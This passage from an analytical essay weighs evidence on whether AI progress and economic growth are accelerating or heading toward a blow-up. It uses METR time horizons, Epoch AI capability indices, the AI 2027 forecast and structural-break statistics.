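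In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model can also blow up, but even the fast version takes about 40 years. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent trends in AI, while Jones and Tonetti base their model on decades of slower automation. Neither set of evidence comes from an economy in which AI does most of the research.

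Physical limits rule out infinite output, but they may allow a great deal of growth first. Nordhaus points out that computers now use roughly ten trillion times less energy per calculation than ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. Computing is a favourable example, because the energy needed to make steel or food can't fall that far. But the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much energy as people use, so even with no gain in efficiency, the economy could grow to about 9,000 times its present size before needing all of it. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 35 years.

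## Do current AI and economic data show a break?

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, about a tenth of the rate Davidson calls explosive. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026. The world economy grew faster than this in the 1960s, so its growth rate shows no upward break.

American figures look slightly better. Output grew by 2.8% in 2024 and by about 2% in 2025. Output per hour worked in business grew by more than 2% in both years, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2019. But it had grown by nearly 3% a year in the decade before 2005, when businesses were adopting the internet, and then slowed.

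It is too early for a structural-break test to confirm a new break in productivity growth. Annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, so the average over n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n points. A lasting rise of one point would take about nine years to exceed two standard errors, even if the analyst fixed the starting date in advance.

Total output could look this ordinary shortly before a break, as in Hanson's example of a small, fast-growing sector. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth is then 3.2% in the first year, 3.6% in the second, 4.7% in the third and 7.8% in the fourth. Measures of AI itself should show a change sooner than total output does.

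### A break in 2024

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the best models often answer nearly all of them correctly within a year or two. To get a longer series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores puts 179 models on one scale, even if they have no benchmark in common.

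Ho and colleagues test for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time. A computer chooses the date where the lines meet, and the method reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of the slope within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. If an acceleration was as likely as not before the test, a positive result would raise its probability to only about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one.

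In the real data, the corner comes in April 2024 and the ratio of the slopes is just below two. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an updated version of the scale, linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration in the task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

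| Series | Break | Progress before | Progress after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year |
| Epoch AI's index, split by type of model | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| METR's task lengths, in Epoch AI's analysis | October 2024 | – | 40% faster |

The second row uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026. It compares two groups of models, so there was no need to search for a break date. The break includes both a jump in level and a change in slope. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the other group, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate.

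Shapes other than a corner also fit the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, including a hyperbola, to each of four measures and tests how well each curve predicts later scores. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated. Separate lines for the two types of model did best across these three, but for any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well.

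The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and its data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so developers can train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

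Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether a new model was a big step or a small one. This makes it hard to tell whether progress is linear or exponential. It matters less for a sharp corner in the curve, which keeps its date under any smooth change of measure. But the data don't clearly favour a corner over a gradual bend, which a change of measure can remove.

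### A second speed-up?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to look for a more recent change. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase.

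If so, this is the feedback that growth models with AI require. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz says that, judging by public models alone, progress could have jumped once and then returned to its old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

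Epoch AI's public index gives some support for a smaller change. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026. A line fitted to the six released before October 2025 rises by 14 points a year, and a line fitted to the other seven rises by 18. The second rate is 1.3 times the first, which is at the bottom of METR's range, and the difference is only about two standard errors. No model released in the two months after June beat the record.

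### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually finishes much faster. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

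| Source | Models covered | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196.5 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 130.8 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Longer trend | About 210 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | About 135 days |

The first two estimates are from METR (2026) and the others from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. A horizon that doubles every 130.8 days grows almost sevenfold each year.

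The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, including their failed attempts. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

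METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. It also reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set has too few tasks that long. This makes a blow-up harder to detect, since a hyperbola and an exponential differ most at the longest horizons.

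*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

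### Scores that flatten and lengths that become infinite

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if the model keeps improving steadily. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, equal steps in capability can take a score from 12% to 50%, then to 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Progress looks rapid over the first two steps and then seems to stall.

A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can become infinite while the model's skill is still finite. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why many people expect it to grow superexponentially. Once a model can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks that take weeks, it should be able to do tasks that take months.

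This argument assumes that difficulty levels off as tasks get longer. Suppose the skill needed for a task of length L is M − c/L, where M is a ceiling and c is a constant. A model with skill S then has a horizon of c/(M − S). If S rises by the same amount every year, the horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when S reaches M. If difficulty instead rises with the logarithm of length, the same steady gain in skill makes the horizon grow exponentially.

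Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship between task length and difficulty on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models whose skill rose steadily would have moved quickly through the easy range and then slowed down, even if the pace of research had not changed. A blow-up would require difficulty to level off as tasks get longer. The longer tasks in these data show no sign of that, though it could still begin at lengths of weeks or months.

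### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast with a blow-up in task length is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One version assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The team later called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

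With that assumption, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The curve is a hyperbola with a scale exponent B of 0.15. The wait depends only on the length of the first doubling and on the 10% figure, which the forecasters chose by judgement. As with any hyperbola, the starting level has no effect.

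GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was an early test of the superexponential curve. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A reader, β-redex, replied that this was strong evidence against the curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. To reach four hours by then, the horizon would have had to double about every 45 days, and no model released that year came close to four hours at 80%. Another reader, Aaron Staley, noted that the best score on a programming benchmark was 75%, while the forecast was 85% by the end of the month.

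This counts against the curve as drawn, but a hyperbola with a later blow-up could still fit. In December 2025, the AI 2027 team published a revised model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. However, the original scenario may have been too cautious about research speed. Mowshowitz calculates that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario.

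### What perplexity can miss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better, but no model can predict everything a person will write, so perplexity has a lower limit above 1. As models approach this limit, the perplexity curve must flatten, even if their other abilities are improving at an accelerating rate.

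Reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The 2024 break coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, so a perplexity series might not show much of it.

### A faster exponential or a hyperbola?

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon. Exponential growth in the time horizon should therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's index, and hyperbolic growth should appear as a curve that bends upward.

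The data on the 13 record-setting reasoning models are consistent with both a straight line and a hyperbola in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. A curve fitted to the data bends upward slightly, with its rate of improvement, in points per year, rising by about 2.6 each year (standard error 2.5). A straight line implies no rise, and the hyperbola implies a rise of about 4 if task length doubled every 131 days on average over this period.

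The table shows how many more record-setting models would be needed for the two predictions to differ by three standard errors. This assumes that models keep setting records about seven times a year, as they did up to June 2026, and that their scores stay as close to the trend as they have been.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Blow-up date | Further models needed after June 2026 | When they would be available |
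|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Early 2029 | About 3 | Late 2026 |
| 5% | 2032 | About 7 | Mid-2027 |
| 2% | 2043 | About 17 | Late 2028 |

The models released since June may already be enough to distinguish the fastest of these hyperbolas from a single straight line. But if progress could also have had another break, such as the one METR reports at Anthropic, the hyperbolas must also be compared with a line that has a corner. Such a line can closely follow a hyperbola's smooth bend, so ruling it out would take many more models.
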